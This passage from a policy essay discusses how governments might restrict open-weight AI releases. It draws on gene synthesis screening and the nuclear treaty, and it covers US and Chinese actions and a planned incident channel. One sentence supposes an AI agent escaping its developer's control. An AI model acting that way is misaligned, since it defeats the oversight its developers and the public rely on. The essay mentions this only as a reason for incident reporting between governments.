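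Smaller suppliers helped set the standard in the gene synthesis industry. In 2009 a mostly German group of companies proposed a code that required human experts to review suspicious orders. Two of the largest suppliers wanted a cheaper, automated system. According to Stephen Maurer, a legal scholar who followed the dispute, criticism from customers and others led the two companies to drop their plan. They joined other large suppliers in the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose rules included human review. The consortium has claimed its members account for about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity.

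The remaining suppliers did not join the consortium, and membership did not guarantee good screening. In 2023, with the FBI's knowledge, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested 38 suppliers with disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus. Thirty-six sent the material, including nearly all the consortium members in the sample. The orders were designed to evade screening, as a capable attacker's would be, so the test is weak evidence of how often suppliers catch careless buyers.

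Since 2010, the US government had asked suppliers to screen orders but had not required it. In 2024 it announced that scientists with federal research money would have to buy from suppliers that screen, so a supplier that refused would lose a large group of customers. President Trump ordered a replacement policy in May 2025, and his administration missed its own 90-day deadline for producing one, so the 2024 rule had little time to change anyone's behaviour.

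The same method might work for AI if government agencies bought only models that had passed certain tests, including open models run through a commercial host. This would influence followers that want government customers, such as Cohere or Mistral. It would not affect a person who downloads the weights, just as a government purchasing rule for DNA does not stop a private buyer from ordering from an unscreened supplier.

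### A follower that a state protects

A Chinese developer is a company, but its government can shield it from American pressure. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights despite an American threat of sanctions, and the Chinese government proposed countermeasures when the United States later sanctioned other Chinese entities.

American leaders trying to discipline Moonshot, a Chinese developer, are in a similar position to the United States trying to discipline a Soviet ally during the Cold War. The United States could pressure Britain and West Germany because they depended on it, but it could not pressure Poland in the same way. Moonshot does depend on American chips, which gives the US government some influence over when it can train its next model, but only the Chinese government can stop the release of a finished model.

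The Chinese government has the legal means to restrict AI releases. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI services to the Chinese public have had to register them and, in many cases, pass a security assessment. These rules mostly concern political content and other material the government considers harmful, and they do not apply to services that the Chinese public cannot use. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments written by a state-backed industry alliance. They promised, among other things, to test their models for risks, but the alliance set no capability level at which they would withhold a release.

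Beijing is not publicly known to have blocked or delayed the publication of a model's weights. The export rules its commerce ministry proposed in October would automatically approve open-source technology. Z.ai presented its two-week delay of GLM-5.3 as its own decision, and Alibaba had commercial reasons to keep Qwen4-Max closed. Officials could have given private instructions that left no public trace, but the government has so far treated open weights mostly as an advantage for China.

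Washington has intervened more often, though almost always against leaders. In June 2026 an executive order asked frontier developers to submit models for voluntary review up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the government also used export controls that month to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners. No comparable action against an American follower is publicly known, and Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open in October. Each government has therefore done little to restrict its own followers' open releases, which makes it harder for either to ask the other for limits.

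### What the US–China dialogue could add

The two governments began to discuss AI more formally in September 2026. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios and Reuters. Washington calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, while China calls it the China–U.S. AI Dialogue in its statement.

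The incident channel could help when an AI agent escapes its developer's control or a dangerous model leaks, though it would not change what a follower releases. A government that knew the source of an attack could respond faster and would be less likely to mistake the attack for a deliberate act by the other side.

To affect releases, the two governments would have to agree on a test, such as whether a model gives serious help with biological weapons, and each would have to bar its own developers from publishing a model that failed. Each government would then discipline the companies it has the power to regulate. American developers could also cooperate without antitrust risk, because they would be obeying a law.

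Coe and Vaynman argue that the superpowers enforced the nuclear treaty because each had something to fear from the spread of weapons to other states, which suggests that such a deal might hold for capabilities whose spread threatens both powers. The United States and China could both lose a great deal if criminals or terrorists obtained a model that could design a pathogen, and neither gains much from giving away that ability. Their interests overlap less on hacking, since both governments use it against each other and might want to keep their own developers' best tools.

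The 1968 nuclear treaty let both superpowers keep their arsenals and required other states to give something up. A limit on open weights would be even more lopsided. It would mainly restrict China's developers, because the leading American developers already keep their best weights private. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes *China Daily*, a state newspaper, calling the American pacing proposal a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". China made similar complaints about the nuclear treaty and did not join until 1992, nearly three decades after its first test, when it could do so as a recognised nuclear power.

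Verdier's mixture of threats and bribes would therefore need a bribe, and the obvious one is access to advanced American chips, which Chinese developers want badly. But Lau and colleagues report that in November members of Congress from both parties were pushing to tighten chip controls through the defence bill. Democrats also won both houses of Congress that month, so Chinese negotiators cannot be sure that the next Congress would accept a concession Trump made.

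A limit on releases would be easier to verify than a limit on training. Once a company publishes its weights, anyone can test them, as British and American government testers did with Kimi K3. Inspectors would not need access to a data centre in the other country. But a government would discover a breach only after thousands of people had downloaded the model, so testing would have to happen before publication, and each side would have to trust the other's results or repeat them.

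That trust is scarce. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns that rivalry among the United States, China and Russia is eroding even the nuclear weapons cooperation that survived the Cold War. An agreement on AI would also soon have to cover developers in other countries. If American and Chinese companies both withheld a dangerous model, a developer in France, South Korea or the United Arab Emirates might be the next to match it, and the two governments would have to decide together whether to press that developer to withhold its model too.
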